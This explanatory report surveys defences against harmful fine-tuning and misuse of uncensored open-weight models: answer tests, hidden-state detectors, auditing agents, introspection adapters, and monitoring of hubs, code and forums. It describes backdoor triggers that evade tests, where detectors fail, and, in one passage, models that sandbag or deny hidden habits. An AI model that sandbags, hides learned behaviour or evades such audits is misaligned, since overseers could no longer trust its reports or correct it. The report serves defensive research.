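A service that tracked a model's weights during training might get a warning before the answers deteriorated badly. In the same study, as the Qwen model was trained on Dolly, its weights at first moved quickly in the harmful direction while its safety score slipped only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell to below 1. The researchers used this pattern to explain the damage and did not test it as an alarm.

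### Testing the finished model's answers

After training, a service can ask the model harmful questions and count how often it complies, as OpenAI does before releasing a customer's model. OpenAI tells customers which categories of harm their model failed, but its guide does not give the pass thresholds or the share of harmless models that fail.

Egler and colleagues evaluated this kind of test using Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful questions. An AI auditor given only the results caught 19.4 per cent of harmful models at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and 29.4 per cent when that rate was 5 per cent. Many of the harmful models answered plain questions fairly safely and became dangerous only when a question included an instruction or phrase from their training data.

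A test can also miss rare behaviour that has no trigger. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction f of requests, n test questions will all come back clean with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

A test of 330 questions has a 72 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one request in a thousand. About 3,000 questions would reduce that to 5 per cent. If the test missed the fault and the customer's product handled a million similar requests, about a thousand of them would get a harmful answer. Asking more questions is little help against a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

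Answer tests can also fail harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes training a new model on a data-analysis dataset that had previously passed. The settings were the same, but the new model failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. One report isn't enough to tell how common the problem is, but it shows that a model can fail for reasons other than the customer's data.

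### Comparing hidden states before and after training

A fine-tune may change how a model processes a prompt before it noticeably changes the answers. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares these lists in the original and the fine-tuned model. The checker runs 10 to 30 prompts on the subject of the fine-tune through both models, takes the hidden state h of a middle layer at the end of each prompt, and subtracts one from the other:

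Δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Much of this difference comes from changes in style, such as punctuation and formatting. Parekh filters these out with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state into a few features from a large set, and sets the style features to zero. The model's score is the squared length of the remaining difference, averaged over the prompts. The method flags a model if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes. It doesn't need any examples of harm, and neither model has to write an answer.

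Parekh fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights on medical advice, 1 to 20 per cent of it harmful. Even at 1 per cent, the detector's AUC was 1.000, a perfect score. Harmless training on a legal persona or on random text produced no signal. With 5 per cent harmful advice, the detector flagged the training run at the first checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), so a service could have stopped the job early.

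For comparison, Parekh used a method that exaggerates the difference between the two models' answers. It found no harm until 7.5 per cent of the training data was harmful. But the test had only 30 prompts, and if 5 per cent of a model's answers were harmful, a test that short would miss them all about a fifth of the time. A longer test might have found harm at a lower percentage of harmful data.

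CANARY may also perform worse in practice than in the experiment. The false-positive rate of under 2.5 per cent follows from where Parekh set the threshold and assumes that other clean fine-tunes resemble the ones tested, but those from a real service's customers would vary much more. At 1 per cent contamination, the harmful and clean scores were 3.28 standard deviations apart on average. If both follow bell curves, a threshold at two standard deviations would catch about 90 per cent of such cases, slightly fewer than the perfect result suggests.

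Small LoRA adapters are a bigger problem. With rank-4 adapters, the AUC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86, so the detector would catch only about a quarter to a third of harmful fine-tunes at the same threshold. Microsoft uses LoRA in its fine-tuning service, so this could affect many real jobs. Parekh argues that a small adapter also limits how much harm an attacker can add. Earlier experiments count against this. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues compared, LoRA needed the fewest harmful examples, and a rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

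The method also did worse on SmolLM2, whose clean fine-tunes varied widely, than on the other three models Parekh tried. The largest of the four had only 2 billion weights, and Parekh calls a test on models with 70 billion or more the most important open problem.

If the method holds up, it could also help repair affected models. Suppressing 16 of the features that fine-tuning had strengthened reduced a contaminated model's share of harmful answers from 70 to 10 per cent, with no loss of fluency.

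### Auditing agents

A human investigator would look at the training data, form a suspicion and test the model for it. Egler and colleagues automated this with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The agent could view training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, send the same question to the original and fine-tuned models, and write small programs. It could also adapt the 330-question test, for instance by adding an odd phrase that kept appearing in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

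For each set of tools, they ran 20 audits of every model, or 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

| What the agent could use | Caught with no false positives | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
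| All of these, with summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, with ten audits and a final review | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The best-known detection rate, 56.2 per cent, is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how the agent scored one or two harmless jobs. With the same tools and no false positives allowed, the agent caught only 6.2 per cent of attacks. A single false alarm in 100 audits is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of anything from almost zero to about 5 per cent. The 100 audits covered only five harmless datasets, so they are even weaker evidence about a service with thousands of different customers. It is safer to conclude that a good audit caught about half of these attacks.

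The agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once, including some that neither the moderation tool nor the ordinary test had revealed. It did worst when the data contained nothing a reader could recognise as suspicious. The researchers tried to distract it with misleading training data and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker could succeed.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. Whether flagging it counts as an error depends on what the service wants to stop. A flag would be a useful warning that the model had become less safe, even though it would be unfair to accuse the customer. The agent also gave high scores to a model trained on biological data because it mistook the data for false medical information.

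A basic audit with access to the data and both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average. Ten audits and a review would presumably cost more than $10. With the basic tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 per cent of the attacks and Sonnet 4 caught 20.3 per cent. The researchers could not use Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, because its safeguards stopped it from handling some of the material. Today's models might be better auditors, but attackers can use them too.

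### Introspection adapters

When an auditor without the training data asks a fine-tuned model what it has learned, the answer is seldom reliable. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with about 600 altered versions of Llama 3.3, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that, when attached to any of these versions, made it describe its own habit. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. An auditor can attach the finished adapter to other models based on Llama 3.3 and ask whether they behave unusually.

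They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden habits and to deny them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best tool that examines a model's internals. The investigator had ten guesses for each model and needed only one to be correct.

The researchers also built nine models that answered harmful requests only when the requests were encoded. With five guesses, a version of the method without an investigator found the missing refusals in 57.8 per cent of attempts, and it succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's training had included nothing similar. Its output showed that the models would comply with harmful requests but not that the requests had to be encoded, so a tester would still have had to work that out.

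These percentages are not comparable with the auditing agent's because every model in both tests had something to find. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false-positive rate and tends to report habits from its own training that the model does not have. In one experiment, they looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Two models that sandbagged reported it in 33.0 per cent of their answers, but models that did not sandbag also reported it in 15.8 per cent. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. If one model in a thousand sandbagged, a report would raise the probability to about two in a thousand.

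Building the adapter also takes a lot of work, because someone has to create hundreds of altered models first. Once built, it takes little work to use, which suits a company that hosts thousands of fine-tunes of the same model. The researchers have published their adapters, so people who download a version of Llama 3.3 can use them too, provided they treat the answers as suggestions for further tests.

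### How many flags would be right

Most customers of a fine-tuning service are presumably honest, and this makes even a small false-positive rate a serious problem. Suppose a service handles 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would raise

100 × 0.50 + 99,900 × 0.01 = 50 + 999 = 1,049

flags, of which only 50, or fewer than one in 20, would be right. In general, if π is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

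πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The auditing agent's results give the following figures for the same 100,000 jobs.

| Detector | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools: 56.2% caught, 1% false positives | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| The same, if the true false-positive rate is 5% | 56 | 4,995 | 1.1% |
| Ten audits and a review: 49.4% caught, no false positives | 49 | 0 | 100% |
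| The same, if the true false-positive rate is 3% | 49 | 2,997 | 1.6% |

The two rows for ten audits and a review show how uncertain the false-positive rate is. A detector that raises no false alarms in 100 audits could be perfect, or it could wrongly flag about 3 per cent of harmless jobs. For half of the all-tools agent's flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.06 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a service would have to audit about 5,300 different harmless jobs without a false alarm. A large service might have that many past jobs, but it would first have to establish that they were harmless.

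How the service responds to a flag matters as much as the detector. Automatically blocking every flagged job would stop 56 dangerous customers but also 999 honest ones. If a person spent half an hour on each flag instead, the 1,055 flags would take about 530 hours, or 13 working weeks, which a large company could staff. Reviewers might also find that some honest customers had weakened a model by accident, and could warn them.

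Reviewers would have less work if they examined only jobs that failed both the first check and a second one of a different kind. If the second check had the same rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 32 harmful and 10 harmless jobs would fail both. In practice the errors would probably overlap. For example, the Kashmiri model might look suspicious to both an answer test and an agent. Requiring two failures would also let more harmful jobs through.

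*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against attacks from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. A service could therefore use several kinds of check to catch different attacks, but flagging every job that fails any of them would produce more false alarms.

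Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2 per cent chance of being caught, someone who tried three times would have an 82 per cent chance of getting at least one model through. The service therefore has to act against the account as well as the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

### What fine-tuning services do now

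OpenAI and Microsoft describe fairly simple checks in their guides. Microsoft's 2025 guidance describes a data filter, as well as a test of the finished model that is much like OpenAI's. It is less clear which checks Google applies to the models it tunes for customers.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 2 July 2026 it has accepted training jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will stop accepting jobs altogether on 6 January 2027. On 14 January 2027 it will switch off GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models in its fine-tuning guide, along with every fine-tuned version of them. The third, GPT-4.1 nano, is not on its list of planned shutdowns.

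Other companies, including Google, have continued to offer fine-tuning. Microsoft still offered it in May 2026, and Tessl, a software company, reports that businesses can also fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon. Tessl adds that OpenAI's decision does not affect people who fine-tune open-weight models with LoRA. A customer who switches from OpenAI's service to a downloaded model can use the same dataset, but no company will screen the data or test the result unless the customer arranges it.

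## Watching model hubs and public traces for early signs of misuse

When a person alters a model on a private computer, nobody else can screen the data or test the result. But people rarely work entirely alone. They ask others for files, upload what they make, publish code, leave servers open to the internet and talk on forums. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring the misuse of altered open-weight models as a continuing challenge. Monitors have to rely mostly on public traces, and the earliest ones usually reveal the least about harm.

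### Requests for models that do not exist yet

A request for a model can appear before the model does. In late 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users offer a virtual currency (1,000 units cost a dollar) to whoever best supplies what they want. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. In 2,936 of them (61 per cent), users wanted a LoRA adapter.

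The researchers found 323 requests for images or models of real people, and 290 of those (90 per cent) targeted women, mostly actresses. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, which Civitai's rules prohibited. The site put a notice about real people's likenesses on 58 per cent of the sexual requests, compared with 86 per cent of the other 299.

These requests were easy to find because someone who wants a model of a particular woman has to say who she is. GPT-4.1 flagged 346 requests as deepfakes, and a person who checked them all confirmed 323, or 93 per cent. In the earlier example of a fine-tuning service, where customers can hide why they are retraining a model, about 5 per cent of an auditing agent's flags were right. GPT-4.1 probably missed some sexual requests, because it refused to process the explicit images and had only the titles and descriptions.

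Anyone could read the bounties, but only Civitai could see what users sent one another privately. Bounties also miss everyone who makes an adapter alone or asks a friend. A request can be more or less harmful than it looks. Someone who posts tame sample pictures may want pornography, while three requesters said the pictures showed themselves and a fourth said they showed his wife, though nobody could check these claims.

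Requests for models of private people deserve particular attention, because it is harder to think of an innocent reason to pay strangers for a model of someone unknown than for one of an actress with fans. In November 2023, soon after the bounty feature appeared, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one bounty for a model of a person with no significant public presence online.

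### Names, tags and links between models

Anyone can collect an uploaded model's name, tags, description and declared parent (the model its maker says it came from). Lambert and Brand use the declared parent to count the new models people build on each model family. They exclude repackaged copies and models with five or fewer downloads, but still attribute a spike in June 2024 mostly to spam. An uploader can also leave the parent blank or give the file an unremarkable name, as the volunteers who moved Civitai's banned adapters did.

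A model's connections, such as the dataset it was trained on, can reveal that it is harmful even when its page does not state this openly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, describe a model whose page never mentioned safeguards but named a training dataset known to contain harmful material. When they tested the model, it answered 93 per cent of harmful requests.

The researchers wanted to find such models on a large scale. Hugging Face had more than 700,000 models by June 2024, and installing them one after another, at ten minutes or more each, would have taken more than 13 years. So they narrowed the search to 15 terms such as "uncensored" and 41 well-known model names, and added models from a directory and from suspicious apps. This gave them 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets used to train them.

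They then drew a map of these models and datasets, with an arrow from each parent to whatever someone had made from it by fine-tuning, merging, compression or abliteration. A language model turned the text of each page into a list of 4,096 numbers, h. For each model v, a second program combined the lists of its neighbours u on the map:

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

W is a table of weights, and αᵥᵤ determines how much each neighbour counts. The program learned both from labelled examples: 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 models with safety training, 89 uncensored datasets and 82 cleaned datasets. It then used h′ᵥ to estimate the probability that v was uncensored, and labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored. It did not examine the rest of the 700,000.

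To check its accuracy, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the labelled examples and had the program classify them.

| Method | Labelled models classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Matching keywords | 74.2% |
| A language model that reads each page | 85.4% |
| A simple method that spreads labels along the links | 87.0% |
| Links and page text together | 98.9% |

Combining links and text clearly helped, but the test was easier than the real task. Most of the uncensored examples carried an "uncensored" tag, and the rest came from a directory of uncensored models. The safe examples came from official organisations that described their safety training. The test hardly covered the many hobbyist models on the hub that have no clear label.

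Lin and colleagues also put 55 harmful requests to 106 of the models. The 84 they considered uncensored answered 69 per cent of the requests on average, and the other 22 answered 23 per cent. They say this confirmed that all 84 were uncensored. However, they picked equal numbers of models made by each of four methods and then added the models these were made from, so the 84 are not representative of all 11,598, three-quarters of which are compressed copies.

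A bigger problem is that the study counts any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including models that never had any. At least seven of the ten most downloaded are ordinary releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, and these seven account for about 40 per cent of all downloads in the study. The total is therefore not comparable with 10a Labs' count of models whose uploaders had removed the safeguards.

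Hugging Face had put a "not for all audiences" label on only 1,916 of the 11,598 models (16.52 per cent). Lin and colleagues treat these as the models the company had identified as breaking its content policy. The low share suggests that a hub which waits for reports will miss many violations, although the unlabelled models include Mistral's ordinary releases, which broke no obvious rule. A hub that watches only its own site will miss still more, because a third of the models (3,826) also appeared on at least one of five other platforms.

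### Comparing weights to find an undeclared parent

An uploader can lie about a model's parent, but the weights still hold evidence of it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights are much closer to its parent's than to those of an unrelated model with the same design. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, used such properties to rebuild family trees from weights alone, because most model pages don't accurately describe a model's origins.

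Suppose an investigator has an original model A, an uncensored version B and an unlabelled file C. The distance between the weights is 10 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 11 for A and C. If B came from A and C came from B, the links in the family tree add up to 10 + 2 = 12. If B and C both came directly from A, the links add up to 10 + 11 = 21. The smaller total suggests that C came from B. Horwitz and colleagues similarly search for the tree with the smallest total distance. Distance alone cannot show which of two models came first, so their method also needs clues about direction.

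The difference can sometimes reveal how someone altered the model. If a person merged a LoRA adapter into matrix W₀ to get W, then

W − W₀ = BA

and the rank of the difference is at most the rank of the adapter. Full fine-tuning usually leaves a much less simple pattern, while the simplest form of abliteration leaves a difference of rank 1. Compression blurs these patterns because it rounds every weight.

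An investigator who finds a criminal service may be unable to get its model's weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to trace a model's ancestry using only the probabilities it gives to the successive words of a chosen text. Fine-tuned models give unusually high probabilities to their own training examples, and models later built from them inherit this. The researchers tested the method on 25 model family trees, and one version outperformed all the others they compared. Most chat services do not show these probabilities, though, so the investigator might need the operator's cooperation.

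A hub is best placed to compare weights because it already stores the files, but outside researchers can do the same for public models. Comparing weights misses models trained from scratch on another model's answers. It can also cast suspicion on the wrong person. For example, someone may build a harmless medical chatbot from an uncensored model only because that model answered questions about drugs. Casper and colleagues list tracing models' origins among the open technical problems for managing open-weight models.

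### Code, web services and exposed servers

A model that people have built into software is closer to being used than one that is only posted on a hub. 10a Labs' search of GitHub showed which uncensored models developers choose, and 110 of the applications it found connect to the messaging service Telegram. Users of these applications can reach an uncensored model without visiting a hub or installing anything.

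The choice of measure affects which models look important. The Dolphin family appears in 499 applications and HuiHui AI's models in only 109, but those 109 have more than a third of all the stars. Estimates of malicious use also depend on definitions. 10a Labs called 25 per cent of the applications it examined explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues put 14 of the 229 they found on GitHub (6 per cent) in that category, all of them for sexual role-play or stories.

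Websites that sell access to a chatbot reveal less, because customers cannot see the model's files. Lin and colleagues found 188 that advertised uncensored chat. They identified models behind 65 of them by reading settings pages and user discussions and by monitoring network traffic. Of those 65, 52 used an uncensored open-weight model. One service, Muah.AI, had renamed two Dolphin models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", but its users discussed the models' real names on Discord. The models behind the other 123 websites remain unknown.

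Some private computers are visible from outside because their owners have misconfigured them. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, searched for such machines for 293 days and found them at 175,108 addresses in 130 countries (*Silent Brothers*, January 2026).

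At least 201 of these servers, or about one in 900, used standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. Those instructions are prompts, so their use doesn't show that anyone had altered the model's weights. SentinelLABS regards 201 as a minimum because many servers do not reveal their instructions. Its ranking of the most common model families, led by Llama, does not separate altered versions from originals.

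The number of machines is uncertain too. More than a third of the addresses appeared only once in the scans, and home connections often change address, so one computer may have been counted several times. SentinelLABS could not determine the network type of 16 to 19 per cent of the addresses, depending on the method, which makes their owners harder to contact. An exposed server is also weak evidence against its owner, since a stranger may be using it for crime at the owner's expense. The scans will also miss criminals who are careful not to expose their servers.

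### Forums, threat reports and incident databases

Evidence of use tends to be the last sign to appear. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 posts from three criminal forums by searching for the names of uncensored models, and kept 32 after filtering them and reading what was left. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users mostly explained how to build a free alternative at home. Counting every post that matched a model's name would have overstated the activity by a factor of about 500.

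The choice of forum matters as well. *It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) examined sexual deepfakes on 4chan and Reddit between June and November 2025. Users of 4chan, who tend to have more technical skill, shared 156 adapters aimed at 141 female celebrities, while Reddit users shared links to 54 commercial undressing apps. Someone who watched only Reddit could have concluded that fine-tuning played little part in this abuse.

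Forum traffic may also fall even if abuse does not decline. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make their own images in private as the legal consequences of sharing them grow. New laws could therefore reduce how many images circulate and make the remaining abuse harder to see.

Security companies publish the strongest evidence of use, because they sometimes obtain an attacker's files. They learn mainly about attacks on their customers and attackers who make mistakes, and they have a commercial reason to publicise threats. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, can reveal patterns across cases, but they rarely give the first warning because they rely largely on press coverage. They would be more useful here if each entry recorded which model the person used, whether anyone had altered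 its weights, and how investigators knew.

Investigators might also trace an image or text back to a model. Bengio and colleagues report progress in marking AI output and identifying the model that produced it, but fairly simple editing can remove or forge the marks.

### How early the signals came

Two cases show whether these signals appear early enough to be useful. The earliest celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted date from November 2022. CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, became publicly known in May 2024, when Recorded Future described articles that still contained instructions to a language model.

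| Stage | Deepfake adapters | CopyCop |
|---|---|---|
| First public trace | November 2022, on Civitai | By May 2024, in the network's articles |
| First sign of an altered model | The same | January 2025, when John Mark Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama |
| Harm or use documented | November 2023, though with a different kind of tool | September 2025, when Recorded Future named two likely models |
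| A major response | May 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people | December 2024, when the US Treasury imposed sanctions |

The deepfake adapters were visible from the start, because their makers labelled them "Celebrity" on a public website where anyone could have counted them. By November 2023 journalists had also found victims. Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) identified a Canadian schoolteacher, an American professional and a 17-year-old actress in sexual deepfakes. The case shows that people were already using AI image tools against private individuals. It does not prove that a shared adapter caused harm, because the images came from a hosted service to which users uploaded a face.

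Civitai's ban came 18 months after that report and 30 months after the first adapters. The site acted under pressure from payment companies, and nothing suggests that it had lacked information. Payment companies could act fast when they wanted to. AnyDream's Stripe account disappeared within about a week of Bellingcat asking about it. The tools also remained available elsewhere. In July 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) still described undressing tools at Hugging Face. Better detection would have made little difference in this case unless someone had been willing to act on it.

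Watching a model hub would not have helped detect CopyCop, because the two suspected models were the most popular of their kind and a propagandist who downloads one looks like any other user. The useful early signs were Dougan's own remarks and mistakes in the articles. The United States sanctioned a Moscow organisation that the Treasury accused of running an AI server and a network of fake news sites with money from Russian military intelligence. It did so nine months before Recorded Future publicly named the likely models, so the government did not need that public identification to act.

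### A proposed set of indicators

Five indicators would cover most of these traces. The thresholds below are untested proposals based on judgement and the available numbers. Reaching a threshold should prompt human review, not automatic deletion.

| Indicator | Threshold for a closer look | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Models of real people | One request or adapter that has a sexual label or targets a private person; otherwise three from one account in 90 days | The hub |
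| A surge in new uncensored models | Twice the monthly average of the past year | Researchers or the hub |
| A hidden parent | The weights match a deleted or uncensored model, the page does not say so, and the file has 1,000 downloads in a month | The hub |
| Adoption by criminal tools | Three unrelated applications that openly advertise crime adopt the same model in 90 days | The code host or app registry |
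| Confirmed use | One case in which a file, log or server identifies an altered model | The investigators, who would alert the hubs |

The first indicator has a low threshold because each case may involve a victim and the flags are usually right. Checking the flags would also take little time. Civitai's 323 deepfake requests came to about 21 a month, so a moderator who spent ten minutes on each would need three and a half hours a month. Checking every new celebrity model, at about 1,300 a month, would have taken about 220 hours a month, which is more than one full-time moderator could do.

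The second alarm would probably have gone off in the first month of Heretic, the program that automates abliteration. In November 2025, people published more than two and a half times as many uncensored originals as in an average earlier month. The alarm would have alerted researchers to the new tool, though not to any crime. Spam could also set it off, so someone would have to look at a sample of the new models before acting on it.

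The thresholds for hidden parents and criminal tools are more arbitrary. Dolphin is so widely used that it might repeatedly exceed the threshold for criminal tools. After one review, the registry could count only new kinds of application. Both indicators would also become less useful as uploaders learned to avoid them, for example by spreading a file across several accounts so that no copy reached 1,000 downloads.

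Of the two historical cases, deepfake adapters would have triggered the first indicator long before Civitai's ban. CopyCop could have triggered only the last indicator, and not before September 2025. Even then, the evidence for the two particular models was probably too weak to meet the threshold. These indicators are therefore much better suited to detecting abuse that depends on sharing specialised files than to detecting a competent operator who quietly uses a popular one.

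Before relying on the thresholds, a hub could test them on its own records from 2024. It would have moderators judge a random sample of the alarms without knowing which indicator raised them, and would also check some models that raised none. If nine out of ten alarms for an indicator were false, the hub could raise that threshold or drop the indicator.

### What hubs could share

Outsiders have to guess at much of the data that model hubs already have. Hugging Face has previously given Lambert and Brand monthly download figures for six leading developers, going back to November 2023. Similar figures for uncensored models would show whether use was rising, especially if the company separated out automated downloads and estimated how many people made the rest. The privacy risk would be small if it published only totals and withheld any below, say, 20.

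Hubs could also share hashes of the files they delete. A hash doesn't identify a file's uploader or the person it depicts, but a mistaken deletion on one site could spread to all the others, so uploaders would need a way to appeal. A public record of removals, with dates and reasons, would let researchers measure how long harmful files stay up. It should omit victims' names, because people could otherwise use a list of deleted deepfake models to decide whom to search for.

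Uploaders would lose some privacy if a hub published each model's likely parent, calculated from the model's weights. This information could reveal a company's undisclosed methods or connect two accounts that a person wanted to keep separate. The hub could reduce this risk by giving the full family trees only to approved researchers and showing the public a warning when a model descends from one the hub has deleted.

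Records of which person downloaded which model would be far more intrusive and less useful than they sound. Suppose a million people download uncensored models and 100 of them use one to commit a serious crime. A list of all the downloaders would contain 9,999 innocent people for every criminal, including security researchers and people who write fiction about violence. The criminals could avoid the list by downloading the same files from another platform. Police who already have a suspect could ask a court for that person's records.
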